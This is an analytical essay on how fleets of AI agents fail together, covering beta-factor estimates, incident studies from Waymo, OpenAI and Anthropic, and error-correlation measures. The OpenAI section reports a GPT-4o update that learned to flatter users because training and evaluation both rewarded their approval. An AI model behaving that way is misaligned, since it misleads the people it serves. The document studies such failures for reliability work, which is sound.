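To account for partial failures, an analyst gives each component a degradation value, such as 1 for complete failure, 0.5 for a component that can still do part of its job and 0.1 for slight damage. Suppose two refund agents read a wrong fare rule. The first gets every refund wrong that day (1) and the second gets some right (0.5). The analyst treats these values as probabilities of failure and records a 50% chance that both agents failed and a 50% chance that only the first did.

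The analyst may also doubt that the two failures had the same cause, perhaps because the second agent's log is incomplete. If the analyst is 50% confident that they did, the event adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the count of joint failures, n₂, and 1 to the count of single failures, n₁. The weights are judgements, and analysts may differ on them, but each has to write theirs down where others can question them. A yes-or-no record would either drop this event or count it as a full joint failure.

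### The beta-factor model

The engineer Karl Fleming proposed the simplest way to use these counts, the beta-factor model, in the 1970s. Let p be the probability that a given agent fails, and β the share of its failures that come from shared causes. The model assumes that a shared cause takes out every agent in the group. Two agents then fail together either because of a shared cause, with probability βp, or because each fails on its own:

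J = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1% and β = 5%, J = 0.0005 + 0.0095², or about 0.06%. Two independent agents would fail together 0.01% of the time.

| Agents in the group | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.059% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.050% |

If the agents were independent, adding a third would make joint failure 100 times rarer. With β at 5%, a third agent makes hardly any difference, because almost all the remaining risk is the shared 0.05%. For small p, β nearly equals the error correlation ρ. In Fleet B, both are about 0.10.

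For a pair of agents, the estimate from coded records is β = 2n₂/(n₁ + 2n₂), where n₁ is the number of single failures and n₂ is the number of joint ones. With 190 single failures and 5 joint ones, there were 200 agent failures and 10 of them were shared, so β is 5%. Dividing the 5 joint events by all 195 events is a common mistake and gives about half the right figure.

The assumption that a shared cause stops every agent is often too strong for a large fleet. The alpha-factor model, which nuclear analysts also use, relaxes it by estimating a separate fraction for events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. An operator with 1,000 agents would have to group these counts into bands, such as 2–10 agents, 11–100 and more than 100, and would have few events in the highest band. The 5% above is only an illustration. A value of β estimated from pumps can't be assumed to hold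 for language models, so an operator has to estimate it from the fleet's own failures or try a range of values.

### Waymo: a shared queue

The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it goes. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to the congestion.

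The power cut was the cause, and the coupling factor was the queue that all the cars' requests went into. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, out of caution, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. The company's cars had also driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Neither the rule's record nor the mileage was evidence of what would happen when a third of the city lost power.

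A short calculation could have revealed the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars are on the road and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every two hours, or about 7 a minute in total, which keeps the staff busy a third of the time. In a small outage, 100 of the cars send one every 20 minutes instead, and the staff can still handle the total of about 11 a minute. If the outage reaches all 800 cars, requests start at 40 a minute. The backlog grows until about 400 cars are standing still, when the other 400 send only as many requests as the staff can answer. Each car then waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

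An operator would notice this in the inventory's column for human reviewers. For each entry, the operator can ask how many agents could need it in the same ten minutes and how many it can serve in that time.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the gridlock could mean moving particular cars first. That may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

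Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue. But if every car gets the information through one feed, that feed is a new shared cause and needs its own entry in the inventory.

An outside analyst coding the event would have to guess the degradation values, because Waymo doesn't report how many cars waited or for how long. The values should clearly be below 1 for much of the fleet, given the 7,000 successful crossings.

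### OpenAI: a test with the same weakness as the training

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

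The shared cause was the model version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals the model learns from. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was the wrong call.

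The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. People often like flattery, so a more flattering model could do better on the test. Because the training and the test both depended on user approval, a larger test would have repeated the error with more statistical confidence. An inventory should therefore also record what each evaluation relies on, and at least one evaluation should not use the signal the model was trained on.

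OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were working on related problems. Such a test would have been the check most likely to catch the fault, and the company said it was adding one. It also said it would hold back launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good.

ChatGPT users could see the flattery. In a fleet of agents, the same change might first show up in the amount of money paid out. An airline whose refund agents had become too agreeable would give refunds to customers who insisted, and satisfaction scores would go up. To catch this, the airline could keep a fixed set of 200 conversations in which a customer demands a refund that the rules don't allow, and run the agents on them every day. If the agents gave in 10 times on a day last week and 30 times today, the increase is unlikely to be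 due to chance. A staged release, which gives a change to a small part of the fleet first, would help only if someone measured the right thing during it.

### Anthropic: three faults at once

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three overlapping infrastructure faults. From 5 August, the company's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version that accepts much longer inputs. Later that month, a misconfiguration on some servers made the models occasionally produce the wrong characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. The third fault arose when a change exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. As a result, the models sometimes failed to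 choose the most probable next word.

An analyst should code these as three events, since each had its own cause. Users could not tell them apart. The faults affected different models and servers at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another, which slowed the diagnosis.

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. Users who reached a wrong server once were likely to reach it again. On Amazon's cloud service, which offers the same model, the fault affected at most 0.18% of requests. An inventory entry that gives only the model's name and version would miss a large difference in exposure between two fleets,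 so it should also record which service delivers the model.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem.

Averaging makes a fault like this hard to see. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks on the right type of server and 30% on the wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.16%. In a test of 1,000 tasks, chance alone typically moves the result by about one percentage point, so the rise would not stand out. If the tester instead runs 100 tasks on each type of server, the expected counts are 10 failures on the right type and 30 on the wrong one. A quality test on the live system,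 with separate results for each type of server, would therefore have revealed the routing fault. Anthropic said afterwards that it would make its quality evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on its production systems.

### Unknown dependencies and events that haven't happened

An operator can roughly estimate how many dependencies are missing from an inventory by having two teams build it separately. If one team finds 40 dependencies, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the second team has found 60% of the first team's items (24 out of 40). If it also found 60% of all dependencies, the total is 30/0.6, or 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing.

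Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, and the estimate works if the two teams' misses are independent. They probably aren't, because a dependency buried deep in a supplier's systems is hard for both teams to find, so four is likely an underestimate. The teams should at least use different methods. For example, one could work from logs and the other from contracts and interviews.

Incident records have a similar gap. Suppose two agents have had 200 failures between them, none shared. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of failure events could still be joint, which corresponds to a β of about 3%. With p at 1%, the pair would then fail together 0.039% of the time, almost four times the rate for independent agents. The 200 failures also come only from conditions the fleet has already met, and β could be much higher under new ones.

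Recording and classifying near misses helps somewhat. The nuclear database includes faults that inspectors found before anyone needed the equipment, and an operator of agents could likewise record a wrong fare rule that an employee corrected before a customer asked about it. Public accounts are a weaker source because companies choose which incidents to explain and how much to disclose, and the incidents that become public tend to be ones customers noticed.

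The inventory also does not record what the Zurich report calls correlation. Two models from different companies, running on different clouds and using different tools, may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. The report predicts that such patterns will emerge through claims, complaints or lawsuits at separate organisations, after the harm has occurred. An operator can look for them earlier by giving both models the same tasks and comparing which tasks each one fails.

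## Measuring how often agents fail on the same tasks

To compare its three models, the airline from the previous section needs to record which tasks each agent fails and calculate how often each pair fails together. It then has to work out how much of the overlap comes from the agents' accuracy and the difficulty of the tasks. Researchers disagree about this last step, and different methods have led to opposite conclusions from the same data.

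### The failure matrix

A failure matrix has a row for each task and a column for each agent, with a 1 where the agent failed and a 0 where it succeeded. Most evaluations report only the average of each column, which doesn't show whether two agents failed on the same tasks.

The tasks should come from the fleet's own work, with extra hard cases, because an agent that fails 1% of ordinary tasks produces only ten failures in 1,000. Each column should be a configuration from the inventory. Changing one item at a time, for example by running one model with two sets of prompts and then two models with one set, lets the operator trace a change in the overlap to that item. Each agent should also do all the tasks twice. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent won't fail on exactly the same tasks both times. The overlap between its two runs shows how much overlap to expect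 when agents share everything.

Grading needs the most care. If the airline's fare rules contain an error and the grader uses the same file as the agents, every agent that repeats the error gets full marks. A language model used as a grader can also hide shared mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that all nine models it tested as graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The operator should therefore grade with code or people where possible, and otherwise have people regrade a sample.

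### Comparing two agents

Suppose the airline gives 1,000 old refund requests to an agent on Model A and an agent on Model B. For each request, the agent chooses a full refund, a partial refund, a voucher or a refusal. Agent A gets 100 requests wrong and agent B gets 120 wrong. Both are wrong on 48 requests, and on 36 of those they choose the same wrong action.

The joint failure rate J is 4.8%, while independent agents would both fail on 10% × 12% = 1.2% of requests. When two agents have different failure rates p₁ and p₂, the error correlation is

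ρ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

which is 0.37 here.

Agreement when both are wrong is the share of joint failures in which the two agents give the same wrong answer. Here it is 36 of 48, or 75%. Agents that chose at random among the three wrong actions would agree 33% of the time. The agreement rate matters if the airline uses one agent to check the other. If the airline acts on their answer whenever they agree, 864 requests will get no further review, and 36 of those decisions will be wrong. The agreement rate doesn't show how often both agents are wrong.

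Goel and colleagues combine the two kinds of information in a measure they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often the agents give the same answer, and c_exp is how often independent agents with the same accuracy would do so. The airline's agents agree on 86.4% of requests. Independent agents would both be right on 90% × 88% = 79.2% of requests and would choose the same wrong action on a third of 10% × 12%, or 0.4%. So c_exp is 79.6% and κ is 6.8/20.4 = 0.33. A κ of 0 means the agents agree as often as independent agents would, and 1 means they always agree. If the airline's agents had never chosen the same wrong action, κ would have been 0.16, while ρ would still have been 0.37.

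The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to each option. For each task, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all tasks is c_obs. Two models that slightly prefer different options therefore don't count as disagreeing completely. An operator who can't see these probabilities could run each task several times and use the share of runs that end in each action instead.

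An operator planning for many agents failing at once needs J and ρ, because a wrong refund and a wrong refusal both leave a customer with a problem. CAPA and the rate of agreement when both agents are wrong better indicate whether one agent can catch another's mistakes.

### Shared mistakes on public benchmarks

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using existing results from two public leaderboards. One, run by the AI company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

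| | Models | Average agreement when both wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 0.42 | 0.127 |
| HELM | 71 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The chance level is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes.

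The comparison can also suggest a dependency that no inventory lists. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. An operator who used both as independent checks would have good reason to ask the suppliers whether the models are related.

Goel and colleagues also found, using CAPA, that similarity rose with accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that copies and closely related models wouldn't distort the result. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind firms use as agents.

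But random guessing is a weak standard of comparison. Multiple-choice questions often include one wrong answer that looks right, and two models with nothing in common could both choose it. Some of the gap between 0.33 and 0.60 therefore comes from how people write questions. Misleading questions could also partly explain the rise with accuracy, because the questions that good models still miss may be the most misleading ones.

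### The effective number of agents

The effective number of agents converts a correlation into something easier to picture. Suppose k agents each fail with probability p, and every pair has error correlation ρ. Let v = p(1 − p) be the variance of one agent's failure indicator. The share of agents that fail on a task is the average of k such indicators, and its variance is

(k v + k(k − 1)ρv) / k² = (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

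For n independent agents the variance would be v/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, n approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, a fleet of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent agents.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models were wrong on 28–36% of the pairs, and their average error correlation was 0.391. The formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18, so the nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96.

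A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of sentences and got effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48. Resampling the 1,000 pairs gives a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31 for the first result. That interval accounts for chance in which sentences were tested, but not for how the result might change with other judges or another kind of task.

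Copies of one model can provide even less independent information. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. This effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 in markets of 5 to 40 copies. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

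The effective number describes how much the fleet's failure count varies, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of the chance that every agent fails. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Multiplying their error rates, as if the judges were independent, predicts 0.04 such pairs. Treating them as 2.18 independent judges predicts about 86. Fleets B and C from the first section both have an effective number of about 10, but only fleet B is at real risk of losing all its agents at once.

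### How hard tasks make separate agents fail together

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. The method, N-version programming, depends on the versions failing independently. It is attracting interest again because language models can write many versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

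Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent teams don't guarantee independent failures. For each task x, let θ(x) be its difficulty, the share of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on it. If an operator picks two versions at random, both fail on task x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over tasks gives

J = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ),

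where p is the average difficulty and also the failure rate of a typical version. The excess over independence, J − p², is exactly the variance of difficulty. It is zero only if every task is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and each agent fails 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each agent fails half. Each agent then fails 6.8% of all tasks. If two agents' failures were independent, both would fail on 0.46% of tasks, but in this example both fail on 2.5%, more than five times as many. Their error correlation is 0.33, although they share no components and never communicate. When the first agent fails, the task is probably hard, so the second agent's chance of failing rises from 6.8% to 37%.

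*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work. The researchers ran each program on the same one million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet some tests caused as many as eight programs to fail, which would practically never happen in a million tests if programs this reliable failed independently. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

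Before the main experiment, each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses how correcting conventional programs against one shared set of test cases makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. An operator who corrects every agent against a shared set faces the same trade-off.

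Differences in difficulty between questions can make language models' errors strongly correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On any one question, the answers from copies of a model varied independently around that model's usual answer. But the usual answer was far off on some questions and close on others, so two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.906 over the whole set. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. A researcher could therefore correctly report that the copies err independently when compared within one question, or that their errors are strongly correlated when compared across all questions.

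### The dispute over task difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They fitted a statistical model in which AI model j gets question i right with probability

Φ(aᵢbⱼ + dᵢ),

where bⱼ is the AI model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy or hard the question is, aᵢ is how much ability matters on that question, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. They subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and correlated what was left. Without the difficulty term, the correlations were strongly positive. With it, they shrank a great deal, and some became slightly negative. On this evidence, the models fail together mostly because some questions are hard.

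A second experiment in the same paper weakens that conclusion. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no remaining correlation among them, even though those models probably have a lot in common. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models to the analysis. This happens because the analysis infers each question's difficulty from the models' own failures. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard, and adjusting for difficulty removes the correlation that the weakness causes. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the tasks can account for any correlation. They leave the question open for HELM, but conclude that some shared behaviour is real for Hugging Face, because the remaining pattern follows who made the models.

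Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring the difficulty of each sentence pair by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. Kohli then shuffled each judge's errors among sentence pairs of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty and removes everything else the judges share. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.06. By another test, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or 13.5% with finer difficulty bands. Goel and colleagues also found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

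These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two methods define difficulty differently. If people find a question easy but almost every language model gets it wrong, Jo and colleagues' method would classify it as hard, and Kohli's would classify it as a weakness the models share. Kohli's judges did share a weakness. When all nine were wrong, 51% of their mistakes were false reports of a contradiction, although only 16.5% of the pairs contained one. A raw correlation doesn't prove that models share a weakness, as Jo and colleagues point out, but difficulty inferred from the same models can't rule one out. A measure of difficulty from outside the fleet is therefore better evidence.

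The airline can make the adjustment with simple arithmetic. Suppose its staff sort the 1,000 refund requests into 800 easy ones and 200 hard ones without seeing the agents' answers.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Agent A fails | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Agent B fails | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Both fail | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Both fail, if independent within each group | 1.5 | 28 | 29.5 |

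The airline would expect 12 joint failures if it ignored difficulty, and 29.5 (the sum of the two groups) if it took difficulty into account. Difficulty therefore explains 17.5 of the 36 excess failures, leaving 18.5 unexplained. The airline should repeat the calculation with a second measure of difficulty, such as the failure rate of agents outside the pair, and report both results if they differ widely.

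The adjustment changes the diagnosis and the remedy, but not the number of joint failures, which is still 48. If the cause is difficulty, replacing Model B with an equally accurate model from another company will probably not help much. Sending the 200 hard requests to people would remove 40 of the 48 joint failures, and rewriting a confusing fare rule might remove some at less cost. If the cause is a weakness that A and B share, a different model or source of information could help. The airline should use the unadjusted figure to decide how many staff to keep on call.

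### How much independence a second provider adds

Three studies allow a rough comparison between copies of one model and a mixture of models. The last two columns show the results of applying the effective-number formula to ten agents.

| | ρ, same model | ρ, different models | Ten copies are worth | Ten different models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
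| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Kohli | not measured | 0.39 | not measured | 2.2 |

The correlations are not strictly comparable, because Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the size of errors and the others measured right and wrong answers. But mixing models lowered the correlation in both studies that tested copies, and the correlation stayed far from zero in all three. For two agents that each fail 10% of tasks, lowering the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40 would reduce the joint failure rate from 7.1% to 4.6%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

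Company is also a weak guide to how different two models are. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13 points. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore be more alike in their errors than two average ones from the same company. Company mattered more in the Hugging Face data, where sharing one added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not clearly distinguish models of the same family from other models.

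*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure, an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that forecast 568 events. This is weaker evidence of shared failures than it looks, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error is then negative when the event happens and positive when it doesn't. If half the events happen, two forecasters who independently pick random numbers between 30% and 70% will have an error correlation of about 0.95.

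Training may be one reason models behave alike. Begin and colleagues compared versions of an open model before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers that raters prefer. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. If companies train towards similar preferences, their models could also become more alike, but this experiment compared only copies of the same model.

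There are easier ways to make agents differ, but some make them less accurate. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. They also raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the highest setting, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. An operator should therefore check the failure rate and J before treating a lower ρ as an improvement. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of its best model.

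On this evidence, a second provider is worth having, but it does not give an operator an independent check. One of its main benefits is that agents on one provider can keep working when the other has an outage or releases a faulty update, provided the two don't rely on the same cloud. The tests can't measure this benefit because they run while both services are working normally.

### Agents on long tasks

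Most of this evidence comes from short questions with one right answer. An agent that rebooks a passenger takes many steps, uses tools and changes records, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory information. Each task has several checks, such as whether the agent edited the right file and released a shared lock. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed 63% of the checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check on about 11% of tasks, but it did so on 25%, because its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. When one check failed, another on the same task was 1.49 times as likely to fail as it would be by chance. The ratio was 2.10 on the easiest third of tasks, judged by how other models did, and 1.04 on the hardest third.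 It seems that on easy tasks the model tended either to misunderstand the whole task or to get everything right.

This clustering is within one agent's run, so it doesn't show that different agents fail together. Five failed checks in one run may come from a single misunderstanding, so each row of a failure matrix should be a whole task. Giving each check its own row would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

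Coding tests compare agents more directly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran one model in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Of 391 tasks, all three agents passed 358, all three failed 15, and their results differed on 18. The agents using Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent failed 19 and 27 tasks respectively, with 16 in common. If their failures had been independent, they would have had about one in common. These counts give an error correlation of 0.69, so the two agents mostly failed the same tasks despite using different harnesses.

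A new harness can change how an agent fails even if it hardly changes the total failure rate. In one test in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a GLM model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, acted too early in 66% of cases with one harness. With another, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act at all in 37%. A refund agent that acts too early pays out money, while one that fails to act leaves a customer waiting. A failure matrix should therefore record the failure mode as well as the 1 or 0.

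There is little evidence on whether agents share failure modes. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared three OpenAI models in one harness and one Claude model in four harnesses. One pair of models shared two groups of failures, another shared one, and the third shared none. Four of the six pairs of harnesses also shared none. But the test generated new tasks as it ran, so the agents didn't all face the same ones, and the counts are too small to support a general conclusion. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) is much larger, with 6,028 runs on 45 benchmarks. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests were the main problems for models from three providers, whichever harness they used. But these categories are broad, so two agents can both write faulty algorithms without failing on the same task.

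None of these studies measured how often agents from different providers fail on the same long tasks in live use. A benchmark also has a fixed mix of tasks, while the mix in live use changes. In the airline's test, both agents failed on 1% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones. If only 2% of live requests are hard on a normal day, the joint failure rate is about 1.4%, much lower than the 4.8% in the test. If a storm cancels hundreds of flights and 40% of requests become hard, the rate rises to 8.6%, even though neither model has changed. Every agent in the fleet would get harder requests on the same day, so an operator who has adjusted for difficulty should add its effect back in before estimating how bad that day could be.

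## Estimating the chance that all agents fail at once

An airline can pass each refund request from one agent to the next until one gets it right, or let its agents vote, but neither method fixes the requests that every agent gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that no method that picks one of the agents' answers can be right more often than 1 − J, where J, the joint failure rate, is the share of requests that every agent gets wrong. It also proves that an operator can't work out J from the correlations between pairs of agents.

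### Three agents with zero correlation

Suppose three agents each fail on half of all tasks, and every pair has an error correlation of zero. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of tasks. But two other, quite different patterns have the same failure rates and correlations. The table gives the share of tasks with each outcome, where 1 is a failure and 0 is a success.

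| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Independent | J = 0 | J = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |

In all three patterns, each agent fails on half of the tasks and each pair fails together on a quarter, as independent agents would. When J is 0, agent 3 fails only if exactly one of the other two fails. When J is 1/4, it fails only if the other two both fail or both succeed. An operator who compared the agents two at a time could not tell the three patterns apart.

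The uncertainty is just as large with more realistic figures. If three agents each fail on 10% of tasks and every pair has an error correlation of 0.40, each pair fails together on 4.6% of tasks. J for all three could be anything from 0 to 4.6%. To get a single figure, the operator has to make an assumption about how the three agents' failures overlap.

### The single-factor Gaussian copula

A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. The single-factor Gaussian copula is popular because it needs only the agents' failure rates and one correlation.

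The model gives each agent a hidden score on each task. The score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a low score means a poor performance. For agent i,

scoreᵢ = √r × F + √(1 − r) × eᵢ.

The shared factor F has the same value for every agent on a given task, so it could represent how easy the task is. The term eᵢ is agent i's own luck. F and all the eᵢ are independent and normally distributed, and r is the correlation between any two agents' scores.

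An agent fails when its score is below a threshold t. If agents fail on a share p of tasks, then t = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Once F is known, the agents are independent, and each fails with probability

q(F) = Φ((t − √r F) / √(1 − r)).

The joint failure rate of k agents is the average of q(F)ᵏ over all values of F. A computer usually has to calculate this average, but it has an exact answer when p and r are both 1/2. The threshold is then 0, and agent i fails when eᵢ is less than −F. All k agents therefore fail when −F is the largest of k + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, which has probability 1/(k + 1). Two agents fail together on a third of tasks, ten on 9.1% and 67 on 1.5%.

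### Using the right correlation

In this model, r is the correlation between hidden scores. Statisticians call it the tetrachoric correlation when they estimate it from yes-or-no outcomes. It is higher than the error correlation ρ, which is calculated from only the 1s and 0s. In the exact example, r is 1/2 and ρ is (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/4) = 1/3.

Confusing the two makes joint failure look much rarer than it is, and the error grows with the number of agents. If an analyst used 1/3 for r in the example, the model would predict that ten agents all fail on 4.4% of tasks, about half the right figure. For 67 agents it would predict 0.18%, one eighth of the right figure.

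To estimate r for a pair, an analyst sets each agent's threshold from its failure rate, then finds the value of r at which the model's joint failure rate matches the observed one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives this procedure for language models. For agents A and B in the airline's test of refund requests, the error correlation was 0.37, but the tetrachoric correlation was about 0.65.

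### Tail dependence

Even with the right correlation, the Gaussian copula has a known weakness in extreme conditions because it has no tail dependence. As one agent's score gets lower, the chance that the other agent's score is at least as low falls towards zero. If r is 0.7 and one agent scores 2 standard deviations below average, the other has a 20% chance of scoring at least as low. That chance is 10% at 3 standard deviations and 5% at 4. It falls because an extremely low score usually comes from both a bad shared factor and the agent's own bad luck, and only the shared factor affects the other agent.

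Unlike the Gaussian copula, some copulas have tail dependence, including the Gumbel copula. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *Actuarial Mathematics and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, drew 5,000 pairs of values from each of these two copulas, with a correlation of about 0.7 in both. Both values were more than 2 standard deviations above average in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. Both were more than 3 standard deviations above average in 1 Gaussian pair and 5 Gumbel pairs.

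Before 2008, banks used the Gaussian copula to price collateralised debt obligations, which divide a pool of bonds or loans into layers that take losses in a fixed order. The safest layer typically lost nothing until about 20% of the pool had defaulted, so its value depended on the chance of many defaults at once. By the end of 2004, the three main rating agencies were using the model. It already appeared not to fit, because each layer's market price implied a different correlation even though every layer depended on the same pool.

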